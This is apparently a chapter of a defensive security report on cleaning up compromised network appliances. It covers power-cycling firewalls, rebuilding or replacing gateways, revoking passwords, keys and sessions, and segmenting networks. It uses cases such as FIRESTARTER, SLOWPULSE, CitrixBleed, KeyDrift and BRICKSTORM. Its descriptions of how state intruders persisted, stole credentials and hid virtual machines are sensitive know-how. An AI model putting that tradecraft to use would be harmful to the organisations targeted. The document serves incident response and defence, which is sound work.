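Cisco says FIRESTARTER persists in FXOS, the base system underneath the firewall software on these models. Neither upgrading to Cisco's September 2025 releases nor an ordinary restart removes it. CSO Online's *Infected Cisco firewalls need cold start to clear persistent Firestarter backdoor* (2026) explains that the owner has to cut the power. This probably works because the malware saves itself during a normal shutdown, much as COATHANGER does, and a sudden loss of power prevents this.

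CISA gave agencies until the end of 24 April to send it core dumps from their firewalls and until 30 April to do a hard reset, according to SecurityWeek. The core dumps rightly came first, because cutting the power would have destroyed the evidence. The directive covered nine series of Firepower and Secure Firewall devices, though CISA had found the malware on only one type, a Firepower running ASA software. But CISA (2026) and its British counterpart think the intruders are using it against both product lines, and the New Zealand NCSC's *FIRESTARTER Malware affecting Cisco ASA and FTD* (2026) repeated the warning the next day.

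These newer firewalls have secure boot, so FIRESTARTER also suggests that secure boot is less decisive than it seemed in 2025. Secure boot probably kept the intruders out of the boot code, but they found another place where their malware could survive an upgrade. The owner can clear that malware by unplugging the firewall, which costs much less than buying a new one.

### What each action removes

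The table combines these cases with the Ivanti attacks. Where no name appears, the answer follows from how the action works.

| Action | Memory | Writable disk | Saved configuration | System image | Boot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Usually (BRUSHFIRE, Line Dancer), but FIRESTARTER needs a power cut | No (COATHANGER, Line Runner) | No | No | No (RayInitiator) |
| Patch | Usually, if the device restarts | Only what the maker has written a clean-up for (Fortinet links) | No | Not reliably (SPAWNANT) | Not reliably (RayInitiator) |
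| Factory reset | Usually | Usually | Yes, until the owner restores a backup | Not reliably (CISA's Ivanti test) | No |
| Reinstallation on a formatted disk | Yes, after a power cut | Yes (COATHANGER) | Yes, until the owner restores a backup | Yes | Not reliably |
| Replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the owner restores a backup (DEPTHCHARGE) | Yes | Yes |

Owners are most likely to overlook the configuration column. Replacing the hardware removes everything else the attacker left behind, but an owner can copy a tampered configuration to any number of new devices.

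For a virtual appliance, the options in the last two rows are nearly the same. An administrator can delete the virtual machine and create a new one from the vendor's image file in under an hour, without buying hardware. This removes both the virtual disk and the virtual boot code. An intruder could survive it only by having broken into the host machine, which is possible but would be a much bigger problem than one compromised gateway.

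### When to patch, rebuild or replace

| Situation | Action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The owner patched well before the first known attack, or strangers could never reach the flaw | Patch only | A short outage |
| The device was exposed during the attacks but shows no sign of an intruder, and the owner is an unlikely target for a state | Patch, cut the power and check the device's traffic | A longer outage and a few hours of work |
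| The device was exposed and the owner is a likely target, or there are signs of an intruder | Reinstall on a formatted disk, or create a new virtual appliance | A day or two of an engineer's time |
| There are signs of an intruder, and the device lacks secure boot, is out of support or contains malware that the maker can't yet explain | Replace | A new device, the wait for delivery and the work of setting it up |

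"Well before" should mean weeks, because attacks usually start before the first known one. CISA allowed a margin of about two weeks for the Ivanti flaw of 2025. In the Barracuda case, no customer could qualify for the first row, because the attacks had gone on for 221 days before the company identified the flaw.

Whether replacement is worth the money depends on how much the owner would lose if an intruder stayed. Suppose a new firewall costs $30,000 more than reinstalling the old one, including the extra work. For a defence firm that would lose $10 million, replacement is worth it if it lowers the chance of the intruder staying by more than 0.3 percentage points. For a small business that would lose $200,000, it has to lower the chance by more than 15 points.

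In the earlier example of Ivanti's checker, the chance of an intruder remaining after a clean scan was 28% for the defence firm and 2.6% for an ordinary owner, such as the small business. If reinstallation removes nine intruders out of ten, the defence firm's chance falls to 2.8%, which is still well over its threshold, so it should buy the new firewall. The small business's chance falls to about 0.3%, so it should keep its old one. Reinstallation would save the small business about $4,700 on average, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. These figures are invented, but they show why CISA and a local accountant can reasonably respond to the same advisory in different ways.

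A firm that expects to need a quick replacement can keep a spare gateway. After a large campaign, thousands of owners may want the same model in the same week, and a compromised gateway can't stay connected while its owner waits for delivery. If the firm already has a second gateway from another maker to use when the first has a flaw with no patch, that one can serve as the spare.

### Moving the settings to a clean device

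The safest way to set up the new device is to re-enter the settings from a written record, but this is tedious on a firewall with two thousand rules, and people make mistakes when they copy by hand. A reasonable compromise is to export the settings as readable text, remove anything nobody can explain, and load the rest. Such text is much less likely than a full database backup to carry a hidden program, but it can still contain an administrator account the intruder created. SecurityWeek reports that UNC4841 added accounts with names of four random characters to about 5% of the gateways it had compromised. Someone reading the list of accounts would probably notice these names.

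An old backup is safe only if it dates from before the break-in. A Barracuda customer in June 2023 would have needed one from before October 2022, when the attacks began. Few companies keep settings that long or would want to restore ones that old. An old backup can still be useful for comparison, since every difference between the old and new settings should match a change that someone remembers making.

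Owners who run two appliances as a pair have to rebuild both before reconnecting them. The pair normally shares one configuration so that either device can take over, and a clean device would receive the compromised one's settings within seconds. For the same reason, an owner who is replacing a device should unplug the old one before connecting the new one. A replacement from the warehouse may also have old software, so it needs every current patch before it is exposed to the internet.

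### Checking that the intruder is gone

An engineer can test a virtual appliance quite thoroughly by copying its disk after the clean installation, loading the settings, copying the disk again and comparing the two copies on another computer. Only settings and logs should differ. A backdoor like DEPTHCHARGE would show up as changed programs or start-up files once its trigger had run. The engineer should repeat the comparison after an ordinary restart, because some malware appears only then. Testing a physical appliance this way may require the maker's help, but an engineer can at least check that the installation file matches the maker's published fingerprint.

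The company should then watch the new device's traffic from another machine, most closely in the first month. UNC4841 changed its tools within two days of Barracuda's first clean-up and returned in greater strength about two weeks later. Intruders who lose a valued gateway will often try to get back in while the stolen passwords still work. Some attempts may come from other machines in the victim's network. UNC4841's FOXTROT backdoor could run on other Linux systems there, and replacing the mail gateway would not remove a copy from another server.

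FIRESTARTER went undetected on a patched firewall for seven months, so one quiet month is encouraging but not conclusive. Investigators also keep finding more of the intruders' servers. The FBI's August 2023 list included internet addresses that nobody had published in the first three months after Barracuda's announcement. Owners who had searched their network logs in June and found nothing needed to search the same logs again in August, which they could do only if they had kept them.

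## Revoking the passwords, sessions and keys an appliance has exposed

Installing a clean gateway doesn't keep out an intruder who stole working passwords from the old one. The owner also has to invalidate every secret that the old device stored or handled. The clean gateway has to come first, because an intruder who still controls the old one can read the new passwords too.

### What a gateway exposes

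| Secret | Where the intruder finds it | How to revoke it | What goes wrong in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local passwords for administrators and users | Saved settings | Set new ones on the rebuilt device | On the old device, the intruder reads the new ones too |
| The gateway's account for querying the company directory | Saved settings | Disable it and create another with fewer rights | A new password saved on the old device leaks at once |
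| Users' passwords | Memory, or an altered login page | Reset them in the directory, twice | Staff who log in through the old device expose their new passwords |
| Session tokens | Memory | End all sessions on the gateway and in cloud services | While the old password works, the intruder can log in again and get a new token |
| Certificates and private keys | Disk | Create new keys, install new certificates, revoke the old ones | Revoking first can cut off staff, and keeping the old key leaves the thief with a copy |
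| API keys (passwords that programs use) and shared secrets | Saved settings | Replace them at both ends | The old device receives the replacements |

CISA's *ED 24-01*, the directive that made US agencies disconnect their Ivanti gateways in early 2024, is the best public model for the order of these steps. Before reconnecting a gateway, agencies had to reset and rebuild it, reload its settings, and replace its certificates, keys and local passwords. They also had to assume that intruders had compromised the directory accounts associated with the gateway. Agencies had to reset those accounts' passwords twice, then revoke their Kerberos tickets, and then revoke their cloud tokens.

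A Kerberos ticket is a Windows network's equivalent of a session token. It normally lasts ten hours, and a computer can renew it for up to a week. Defenders revoke tickets and tokens after resetting passwords, because someone who still has a valid password can get new ones. Microsoft recommends resetting a password twice because directory servers take time to copy a change to one another, and an intruder may be able to use the old password's stored form in the meantime.

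CISA gave agencies until 1 March 2024 to deal with the directory accounts, four weeks after the deadline for disconnecting the gateways. Four weeks is too long for a company that can move faster, because even after the gateway is disconnected, a thief can try the stolen passwords on webmail or any other service that faces the internet.

Once the old gateway is offline, the company can disable the gateway's directory account and reset administrators' passwords without waiting for engineers to finish building the new one. Nobody should enter the new secrets on the old device.

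Some gateways also check one-time codes themselves, so they store the seed from which each user's phone calculates its codes. A thief with the seed can calculate the same codes. In July 2025 Google's investigators described a group that had returned to fully patched SonicWall gateways with passwords and seeds from earlier break-ins. They suspected it was after money. Staff whose seeds were exposed have to enrol their phones again after the gateway is clean.

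The common mistake with private keys is to renew the certificate but keep the same key. The certificate identifies the key's owner, but the gateway uses the key to prove its identity, so a thief who has the key can still impersonate the gateway. Revoking the old certificate helps only if laptops check for revocation, which many programs do unreliably. The theft is more serious if the gateway issues certificates to laptops, because a thief with its signing key can create certificates that pass other machines off as staff laptops. The company then has to replace every certificate signed with that key.

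### Passwords that outlived the patch

In April 2019 Pulse Secure patched CVE-2019-11510, a flaw that let attackers read files, but not run programs, on its VPN gateways without logging in. Some of the files contained plaintext passwords.

A year later, CISA's *Continued Threat Actor Exploitation Post Pulse Secure VPN Patching* described a test of what the flaw exposed. CISA entered a domain administrator's password only to connect a gateway to a Windows directory server, and chose not to save it. Through the flaw, its testers could still read that password, along with the gateway's own administrator password and the password of a user who had opened a remote desktop through the gateway.

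CISA had also investigated break-ins in which intruders used stolen directory passwords months after the victim had installed the patch. It saw some of them connecting as late as 15 February 2020, ten months after the patch came out. The intruders no longer used the internet addresses from which they had exploited the flaw, so blocking those addresses would not have stopped them. Antivirus and EDR software missed the intruders because they used real accounts and ordinary remote-access services.

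At least some of these intruders were criminals. One installed ransomware at hospitals and US government entities, and tried to sell one victim's passwords after failing 30 times to get back into its network. An owner can't judge the danger by who stole a password, because a criminal can sell it to anyone, including a state.

State groups exploited the same flaw. According to Tenable's *US Cybersecurity Agency CISA Alert*, the Iran-based group that US agencies described in 2020 also used a second Pulse Secure flaw, which let an intruder run commands only after logging in. A stolen administrator password would have let an intruder log in and use that flaw, so leaving old passwords in place can make other flaws more dangerous.

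Intruders still look for flaws of this kind. *At The Edge Clear* (2026), a weekly summary from GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, reports that attempts to read files from Cisco and Fortinet VPNs through two flaws from 2018 and 2020 rose about sixfold in mid-November 2026. The Fortinet flaw can reveal users' passwords. In September 2021 someone published logins for about 87,000 Fortinet devices, and Fortinet warned that patched devices remained at risk if their owners had not reset the passwords.

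### The altered login code of 2020 and 2021

The next Pulse Secure intruders collected passwords as staff typed them. Early in 2021 Mandiant investigated break-ins at defence, government and financial organisations. *Check Your Pulse* (Perez, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that the earliest trace in each case led back to the internal addresses that a Pulse Secure gateway gives to remote users. The intruders had exploited flaws from 2019 and 2020 and a new zero-day, CVE-2021-22893.

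The report concentrates on UNC2630, which targeted US defence companies from August 2020 or earlier until March 2021. The group altered the gateway's own login code with malware called SLOWPULSE. Mandiant found four versions:

- One recorded the user name and password during a two-factor login.
- Two accepted a secret password chosen by the intruders. Whoever entered it got in, whatever the directory or the second-factor server had answered.
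- One made a later stage of the login appear successful. Mandiant thought this was probably another way around the second factor.

The versions with a secret password show most clearly why the device has to be dealt with first. A company could reset all its users' passwords and the intruders would still get in, because their password existed only in the altered code. Users' second factors would not stop them either. But when the intruders use this password, the directory server logs a failed login and the gateway logs a successful one for the same attempt, so Perez and colleagues recommend comparing the two logs.

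A second group, UNC2717, used similar tools to attack government agencies around the world from October 2020 to March 2021. By late May, *Re-Checking Your Pulse* (Perez, Jones and colleagues, 2021) had reported 16 families of malware made for these gateways and dozens of compromised organisations in the United States and Europe.

This second report describes two tactics that make revocation harder. In some cases the intruders had created their own administrator accounts on important Windows servers, outside the victim's password management system, so frequent password changes didn't affect those accounts. The intruders also sought out the separate administrator accounts of people whose ordinary accounts they already had. Resetting only the accounts that had logged in through the gateway would have missed both kinds of administrator account.

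On 20 April 2021, CISA (2021) ordered federal agencies to check their Pulse Secure gateways with the maker's integrity tool and report any altered or new files. They had three days, according to Hubbard Radio's *CISA's third cyber emergency directive five months sign things are getting worse*. Between 17 and 20 April, Mandiant saw UNC2630 remove its web shells from dozens of gateways, so the group may have known the order was coming. In at least one case it left behind code that would reinstall them at the next upgrade.

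The accompanying alert, CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021), told victims to change the password of every account that had passed through the gateway, and of every account that those accounts could modify. It warned that a factory reset without these changes would remove the malicious code but might leave the intruder with access. This is the right scope, and it includes everyone in a company where one of the exposed accounts belongs to a domain administrator.

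The alert lists the password change before the factory reset, and Mandiant lists it before the final software upgrade. An owner who followed either list in order could have exposed the new passwords too. The 2024 directive is clearer about the order.

The case that China was responsible grew stronger. In April 2021 Mandiant suspected that UNC2630 worked for the Chinese government and might have ties to APT5, an older Chinese group with a long interest in network devices and defence firms. It had too little evidence to say who sponsored UNC2717. In May it judged that both groups' spying supported Chinese government priorities. The US National Security Agency later treated UNC2630 and APT5 as the same group, and MITRE's *SLOWPULSE* (2024) now lists the malware as APT5's. MITRE's entry draws on published reports, so it adds little independent evidence.

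*VPN flaws allowed Chinese hackers to compromise dozens of Ivanti customers* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Ivanti discovered a Chinese break-in at its subsidiary Pulse Secure in February 2021. Bloomberg's sources, including Ivanti's security chief at the time, said the intruders had used a backdoor in Pulse Secure's VPN software to reach 119 other organisations. In April 2021, Mandiant had written that it saw no indication that the backdoors it found had come through the company's network or its software updates. The two accounts may describe different backdoors, or they may conflict about the same ones. Customers had to replace the same secrets either way, but if the maker's own software contained a backdoor, a fresh installation would have been much less reassuring.

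### The Citrix flaws

In December 2022 the NSA warned that APT5 could break into Citrix ADC, now called NetScaler. NSA's *APT5* (2022) says that an intruder who does this can get around normal login controls. Citrix released a patch for CVE-2022-27518, a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. According to Dark Reading's *Citrix ADC Gateway Users Race Against Hackers Patch Critical Flaw* (2022), the flaw affected only devices that used SAML, a standard that lets one service confirm to another that a user has logged in.

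A gateway that vouches for users through SAML also holds a private key for signing its statements, and every connected service trusts that signature. Someone who copied the key could sign statements for any user without a password or second factor. The owner has to create a new key and make sure each connected service stops accepting the old one, because the thief can still get into any service that trusts it.

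CitrixBleed (CVE-2023-4966) exposed session tokens. An attacker without credentials could send the gateway a malformed request and receive part of its memory in reply, which sometimes included a logged-in user's token. The attacker could then use that token to take over the user's session without a password or second factor.

Citrix released the patch on 10 October 2023. A week later Mandiant reported that attacks had begun in late August and that some hijacked sessions had survived the patch. The patch stopped the gateway from leaking tokens but did not invalidate those already leaked. On 23 October Citrix urged customers to end all sessions. An owner who patched on the first day but did nothing else could have had an intruder in a valid session for most of the two weeks before that advice.

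Owners had to patch first and then end the sessions. If they had ended the sessions first, staff would have logged back in to a gateway that was still leaking, and intruders could have stolen the new session tokens. Changing passwords alone would not have helped, because the gateway doesn't check the password again during a session.

A similar flaw, CVE-2025-5777, became public in June 2025 and was soon called CitrixBleed 2. Citrix told customers with several linked gateways to upgrade all of them before ending sessions. In July, CISA gave federal agencies one day to fix the flaw.

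Criminals and suspected state groups have both exploited Citrix gateways:

| Flaw | Disclosed | Links to states | Links to criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-27518 | December 2022 | APT5, a Chinese group, according to the NSA | None known |
| CitrixBleed | October 2023 | Mandiant tracked four clusters of intruders and named no state | LockBit ransomware affiliates, whose victims included Boeing's parts business |
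| CitrixBleed 2 | June 2025 | Amazon saw a well-resourced group exploit it before disclosure, and named no country | One attacking address had earlier links to the RansomHub ransomware gang |
| CVE-2025-6543 | June 2025 | Used against critical Dutch organisations from early May. TrendAI blames China for attacks on such organisations that year | None known |

The evidence is strongest for APT5 and LockBit, because government agencies named both. An IP address is weak evidence, since several groups can rent or hijack the same machine. CVE-2025-6543 is a separate flaw from CitrixBleed 2, though the two became public within about a week. Some news reports treat all the NetScaler attacks of summer 2025 as one campaign, which makes the evidence for a Chinese role in CitrixBleed 2 look stronger than it is.

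### Keys stolen from Cisco SD-WAN

In an SD-WAN, routers at a company's offices encrypt the traffic they send to each other. The routers' keys pass through the central controller, so an intruder on the controller can collect the keys for many offices without breaking into any of their routers.

Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026) describes malware made for this purpose. A group Talos calls UAT-11473 got into controllers through CVE-2026-20127, a flaw that let it skip the login. According to the *Cisco SD-WAN Hunt Guide* (2026) from ACSC, Australia's cyber agency, intruders could use this flaw to add their own device, which the rest of the SD-WAN trusted.

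The malware, KeyDrift, has two main parts. PolyFlame runs inside the controller program that exchanges messages with the routers. LittleFilch reads those messages after the program decrypts them, picks out the keys for a preset list of routers and saves encrypted copies for the intruders to collect. IntelFusions' *Hackers planted key-stealing implant inside Cisco SD-WAN* (2026) notes that the samples contained no fixed internet address or domain for the malware to contact. Its instructions arrived within the SD-WAN's ordinary management traffic, so a defender looking only for connections to unfamiliar servers would probably have missed the malware.

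The preset list suggests the intruders knew which offices interested them. Cisco Talos saw them target space and satellite services, defence and aerospace technology, and policy research. A stolen key is useful only to someone who can also collect the encrypted traffic, for example at a telecoms company that carries it. Talos has high confidence that KeyDrift was built to steal keys, but this does not prove that anyone used them to read a victim's traffic.

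Cisco's routers replace these keys every day by default, so the stolen keys expire quickly once KeyDrift is gone. While it is still on the controller, it can copy each new set. The owner therefore has to clean the controllers first, then remove any device nobody recognises, replace the controllers' certificates and passwords, and force every router to create new keys. These steps don't protect traffic an intruder has already recorded. The company should assume that anything its listed offices sent each other in that period may be readable, and replace any passwords that crossed those links without further encryption.

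NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026), published eight months before the KeyDrift findings, advises owners to use pairwise keys, which give each pair of routers its own key. One stolen key then exposes only the traffic between two offices. The NSA also recommends the shortest possible session timeout, to limit how long a stolen token is useful.

Talos has high confidence that UAT-11473's servers overlap considerably with Silent Train, a relay network that hides where attacks come from. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the US network operator Lumen, attributes the network to Volt Typhoon in *Silent Train* (2026). Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group known for breaking into US critical infrastructure. The team first saw the network in late 2023, shortly before US authorities disrupted the group's earlier relay network of hijacked routers.

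Silent Train passes traffic through short-lived chains of hijacked home-office routers, internet-connected gadgets and company devices. The operators break into a device when they need it, use it against a chosen target, clean up and move on. Black Lotus Labs says it notified hundreds of victims over three years, including telecoms companies, defence contractors and satellite communications providers. The investigations that followed uncovered four zero-days and probably a fifth.

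Shared servers are a fairly strong link between UAT-11473 and Volt Typhoon, but they don't prove the two are the same group, and Talos doesn't claim they are. The Talos and Lumen reports are not independent attributions, because Talos relies on Lumen's identification of the network and the two companies published on the same day. UAT-11473 could be part of Volt Typhoon, or another Chinese group with access to the same relays.

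A company has to change stolen passwords even if it blocks suspicious addresses, because attackers can log in through relay networks. A login through a hijacked router in the victim's own city looks like an employee working from home. According to CISA, the Pulse Secure intruders of 2021 were already using home routers and storage devices in the victim's country. When attackers change relays after each operation, a list of known bad addresses also goes out of date almost at once.

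### A checklist for 2,000 users

Suppose a company finds an intruder on a VPN gateway that serves 2,000 people. The company has its own Windows directory, uses cloud email and has about 60 administrators. The times below are estimates for a company that has prepared and can manage without the gateway for two days.

| Time | Action | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Disconnect the gateway but leave it switched on, and copy its memory and disk | No traffic comes from its address |
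| First hour | Disable the gateway's directory account and revoke its API keys | The directory and the connected services refuse them |
| Hours 1–4 | Reset the passwords of the 60 administrators and of exposed service accounts (those that programs use), from computers that never connected through the gateway. Revoke their tickets, then their cloud tokens | Old passwords and open sessions no longer work |
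| Hours 4–8 | Look for administrator accounts that nobody recognises, in the directory and on important servers | Each account has a named owner |
| First evening | Give all other users random passwords by script. Revoke their tickets, then their cloud tokens | No user account has a password from before the break-in |
| Day 2 | Let each user choose a new password after an identity check | Users can log in, and the random passwords no longer work |
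| Days 1–2 | Build a clean, patched gateway with new local passwords, a new directory account, new shared secrets, new private keys and new certificates | The settings contain no old secret |
| End of day 2 | Revoke the old certificates, enrol phones again if the gateway held their seeds, and open the new gateway with no saved sessions | An old token and an old certificate both fail |
| Next three months | Watch for attempts to log in with the old passwords | Each attempt has an explanation |

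CISA asks for two password resets. The script does the first, and users do the second when they choose their own new passwords. The script locks the intruder out of 2,000 accounts within minutes, but it also locks out the staff, so the company should warn them beforehand by some means other than email.

The identity checks take the most work. At five minutes each, 2,000 checks would take about 167 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each of ten help-desk staff. If 1,600 people can confirm who they are with a second factor that the gateway never handled, the same ten staff could do the remaining 400 checks in a little over three hours.

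If the intruder may have controlled the directory, the company also has to replace the directory's master key for Kerberos tickets, because anyone who has that key can create valid tickets for any user. This takes two resets, since the directory accepts tickets made with either the current key or the previous one. Administrators should wait at least ten hours between the resets, the normal life of a ticket, or they will disconnect staff and servers that hold legitimate tickets. They should remove the intruder's administrator accounts first, because an intruder who still controls the directory can copy the new key.

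Some attempts to use old passwords will come from phones and printers that still have them saved. An attempt from an unfamiliar address, with a password that was correct last week, probably comes from the intruder or someone who bought the password. Amazon saw logins of this kind fail during the Russian campaign against misconfigured devices. A company can learn from each such attempt which account the thief had and whether someone is still trying to get back in.

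## Limiting what an intruder can reach from an appliance

Cleaning up after a compromised gateway takes a lot of work because a typical gateway can reach most of the company's network. To limit the damage in advance, a company can assume that a state intruder will one day control the gateway, list everything the gateway could connect or log in to, and cut off whatever the gateway doesn't need. The main method is segmentation, which divides a network into zones and allows only approved connections between them.

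### The route UNC5221 took

Kutscher reports that in 2025, after breaking into VPN gateways, UNC5221 first collected passwords from the gateways' configuration files. No network rule can prevent this, because the intruder already controls the device that holds the files. The owner can only limit what those passwords give access to. For example, the account that the gateway uses to look up users in the directory does not need permission to log in to servers.

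UNC5221 then logged in to the VPN with the stolen passwords. An intruder on the gateway can already send traffic from it, but traffic from a VPN login looks more ordinary because it comes from an address in the staff range. The owner can block VPN logins from accounts that belong to programs and raise an alarm when anyone tries one. A second factor at the VPN login helps less than usual, since an intruder on the gateway can copy live sessions or alter the login check. Important servers inside the network should therefore check users again, ideally with a hardware security key.

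Once inside, the group looked for passwords that would give it more access, reading records of administrators' past commands and searching internal documentation. A company can search its own documents before an intruder does and change any passwords it finds. It can also leave a false password in a likely place and raise an alarm if anyone uses it.

Backup servers were another target, because they hold copies of systems that are hard to attack directly. In one case, UNC5221 exported a backup of the system that managed the victim's most powerful accounts and uploaded it to a cloud storage service. The group could then extract the passwords outside the victim's network, where nobody would notice. Kutscher advises companies to keep backup systems separate from the company directory, with their own accounts. This advice is mainly about ransomware, but it would also have made UNC5221's theft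 harder. A rule allowing the backup server to upload only to approved internet addresses would probably have blocked the transfer to cloud storage.

UNC5221 also moved into its victims' virtualisation systems. Many companies run their servers as virtual machines, several to a physical host. VMware's ESXi software runs each host, and a management server called vCenter controls all the hosts. Anyone who controls vCenter can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to the machine. Yoder and colleagues report that intruders did this in at least two cases, copying servers such as company directories and password vaults. They never switched the copies on, so the EDR software on them never ran. One log shows an intruder copying a directory server and deleting the copy within half an hour.

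*vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, a Mandiant guide (Carrera, 2026), recommends encrypting such servers with keys from a separate system, so that a thief can't read a stolen copy. Ordinary administrators should also not be allowed to copy virtual machines. The most important control is to give the gateway and staff laptops no network route to vCenter.

Finally, the group needed to control its backdoors from outside, so it sent encrypted web traffic through legitimate services, including Cloudflare Workers and Heroku, where anyone can host a small program. vCenter needs to contact very few internet addresses, chiefly VMware's update servers. A firewall that blocked all others would have cut off the backdoor and recorded its attempts to connect. Blocking only known bad domains would not have helped, because Yoder and colleagues never saw the intruders use the same control domain against two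 victims.

### The breach at MITRE

MITRE, the research organisation that keeps the public catalogue of hacking groups, has published a detailed account of a break-in on its own network. The intruders exploited the two Ivanti zero-days disclosed on 10 January 2024 to get into NERVE, an unclassified network for research and prototypes. Most of the dates below come from The Hacker News' *MITRE Network Intrusion* (2024).

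| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | Earliest trace of the intruders, a web shell on the Ivanti gateway |
| 5 January 2024 | They take control of NERVE's VMware systems |
| 7 January | They install BRICKSTORM and a web shell there |
| 10 January | Ivanti discloses the flaws and publishes a workaround |
| 11 January | The intruders add another web shell |
| 19 January | They send data out of NERVE |
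| February to mid-March | They keep their access and try to spread further |
| April | MITRE detects the break-in and announces it |

Crumpton and Clancy (2024) explain in *Infiltrating Defenses* that the intruders got around MITRE's second factor by taking over the sessions of logged-in users. They then used a compromised administrator account to enter the VMware systems and created virtual machines directly on the hosts, so vCenter didn't list them. These machines had two network connections, one to the internet and one to the networks that administrators use. An intruder who controls the hosts can therefore connect zones that the company's firewalls keep apart.

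Administrators can find hidden machines by comparing the list of registered virtual machines with those running on each host. Crumpton and Clancy also recommend secure boot. After consulting VMware's security team, they consider it the best way to stop hidden machines from starting again after a reboot.

MITRE says it followed advice from Ivanti and the US government to upgrade, replace and harden the gateway, but Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024) quotes it as admitting that "we did not detect the lateral movement into our VMware infrastructure". MITRE's public statement (2024) called the recommended steps "clearly not enough" and urged other organisations to adopt micro-segmentation, which divides a network into very small zones.

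The advice was not enough because the intruders had already controlled the VMware systems for five days when Ivanti published its workaround. Nothing MITRE did to the gateway could remove them, so MITRE also needed to check every system the gateway could reach. The intruders evidently needed only a user's VPN session to get to the VMware systems, so a separate management network would probably have helped more than any work on the gateway.

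The intruders contacted a directory server on MITRE's corporate network and tried to move in, but failed. MITRE found no sign that they had affected its core network or its partners' systems. A firewall rule may have stopped them, or they may have lacked a working password. Either way, MITRE benefited from keeping its research network separate from its corporate one.

MITRE later blamed a Chinese state group, and Crumpton and Clancy say its behaviour matches UNC5221's.

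### BRICKSTORM at technology and law firms

From March 2025, Google's investigators found BRICKSTORM at American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and software-as-a-service companies. NVISO, a European security company, says intruders had also been using it against European industries since at least 2022.

The group stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days, partly because of where it hid. Yoder and colleagues found BRICKSTORM on Linux and BSD appliances from several makers, and most consistently on vCenter and ESXi. The group typically worked through one infected system and kept at least two others in reserve, so cleaning only one would not have removed the group from the network.

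The group also watched how victims responded. At one organisation, it installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM on vCenter after the investigation had begun, and set it to stay inactive until a date months later, when the investigators might well have left. A company that watches outgoing traffic closely for only a month after a clean-up could miss such a backdoor, but a permanent block on unlisted addresses would still work when the backdoor became active.

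The intruders stole source code by using BRICKSTORM as a relay, which let them browse the victim's internal websites from their own computers. They logged in to code repositories with valid passwords and downloaded whole projects as ZIP files. They also read the email of developers, administrators and people whose work interested the Chinese government, using Microsoft cloud applications that had permission to read every mailbox. Segmentation around the gateway doesn't prevent this access to email, so the company also has to review which applications have that permission.

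Google's investigators think the group had a different purpose for each kind of victim. Law firms had information on US national security and international trade. Yoder and colleagues have high confidence that the group targeted online software providers to reach their customers or their customers' data. Technology companies had code that could help the group find new flaws. Charrier and colleagues warn that such flaws would also endanger the companies' customers, and suggest that targeting code for this purpose may be a new way of developing zero-days.

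This explanation is plausible, especially since the intruders at F5 took reports of unfixed flaws along with source code. But stolen code is also useful to a competitor, and Charrier and colleagues present the search for flaws only as a possibility. A company whose software runs on other organisations' networks should still consider this risk when deciding how much to spend on protecting its code, because its customers could lose far more than it does.

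CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes similar break-ins involving BRICKSTORM at American legal, technology and manufacturing firms, and attributes them to a Chinese group it calls Warp Panda. The group often broke into an edge device and then moved to vCenter. According to SC Media, it exploited flaws in Ivanti and F5 devices. CrowdStrike says the group sometimes exploited flaws in vCenter too, whereas Carrera attributes the intrusions to weak network design and settings. Removing the route to vCenter protects against both flaws and stolen passwords.

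CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report with the NSA and Canada's cyber agency, attributes the malware to Chinese state-sponsored intruders. They kept access to one victim from at least April 2024 to at least 3 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Warp Panda Targets North American Firms in Espionage Campaign*.

The earliest known foothold in that case was a web server, not an edge appliance. Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed* reports that the intruders found a service account's password and used remote desktop to reach a directory server in the same outer zone (the part of a network that holds internet-facing machines). They later obtained an outside IT provider's account and used Windows file sharing to reach the computers that administrators connect through to manage other systems, and a server that confirms users' identities to other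 services. They copied that server's cryptographic keys and eventually took over vCenter.

In an alert about BRICKSTORM, the US Environmental Protection Agency advised organisations to block remote desktop and Windows file sharing from the outer zone to the internal network. In the breach CISA described, this might have stopped the intruder's later moves but not the first, which stayed within the outer zone. A company should therefore protect its internal network from every machine in the outer zone and also limit connections between those machines.

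### How Salt Typhoon collected data from network devices

UNC5807, a Chinese espionage group that mostly attacked telecoms companies, did much of its spying without accessing ordinary servers. Kutscher says its activity is generally consistent with that of Salt Typhoon, the group US officials blamed in 2024 for breaking into several American telecoms companies.

UNC5807 entered through internet-facing network devices. It copied their configurations and used their built-in commands to map the network. Many of these devices also have a restricted command line for advanced maintenance. The group used this command line to create administrator accounts and open remote access on unusual ports, so it could return later.

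The group then used the devices' built-in traffic recording to collect passwords that older protocols send unencrypted, and logged in to more devices with those passwords. It moved from device to device until it found those that carried the data it wanted, and recorded that traffic too. It gathered the recordings on systems that could transfer files, moved them to devices at the network's edge, where monitoring was weaker, and uploaded them to its own servers.

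Segmentation could have made it harder for UNC5807 to move between devices, but it can't protect traffic that has to pass through a compromised one. To protect that traffic, a company should encrypt connections between servers and turn off protocols such as Telnet and unencrypted FTP, even inside its own network. An intruder on a router could still see which machines communicate and how much they send, but could not read the contents.

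Kutscher considers records of administrators' commands among the best evidence of this kind of intrusion, so owners should include them in the logs they send to a separate server. They should also set alerts for new local accounts, remote access on unusual ports and traffic recording that no engineer has requested. Engineers sometimes record traffic to trace a fault, but rarely enough that someone can check each case.

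### Rules for the network around a gateway

The table shows what a VPN gateway needs to contact from its own address. It adapts advice from Carrera and from Yoder and colleagues to a gateway that checks passwords against a company directory.

| Destination | Rule |
|---|---|
| Company directory | Allow encrypted lookups by one account |
| Second-factor server | Allow login checks |
| Log server | Allow the gateway to send logs |
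| Internal time and name servers | Allow |
| The maker's update service | Allow listed addresses only |
| vCenter, backup servers and other management systems | Block and raise an alarm |
| All other internal machines | Block and raise an alarm |
| The rest of the internet | Block new outgoing connections and raise an alarm |

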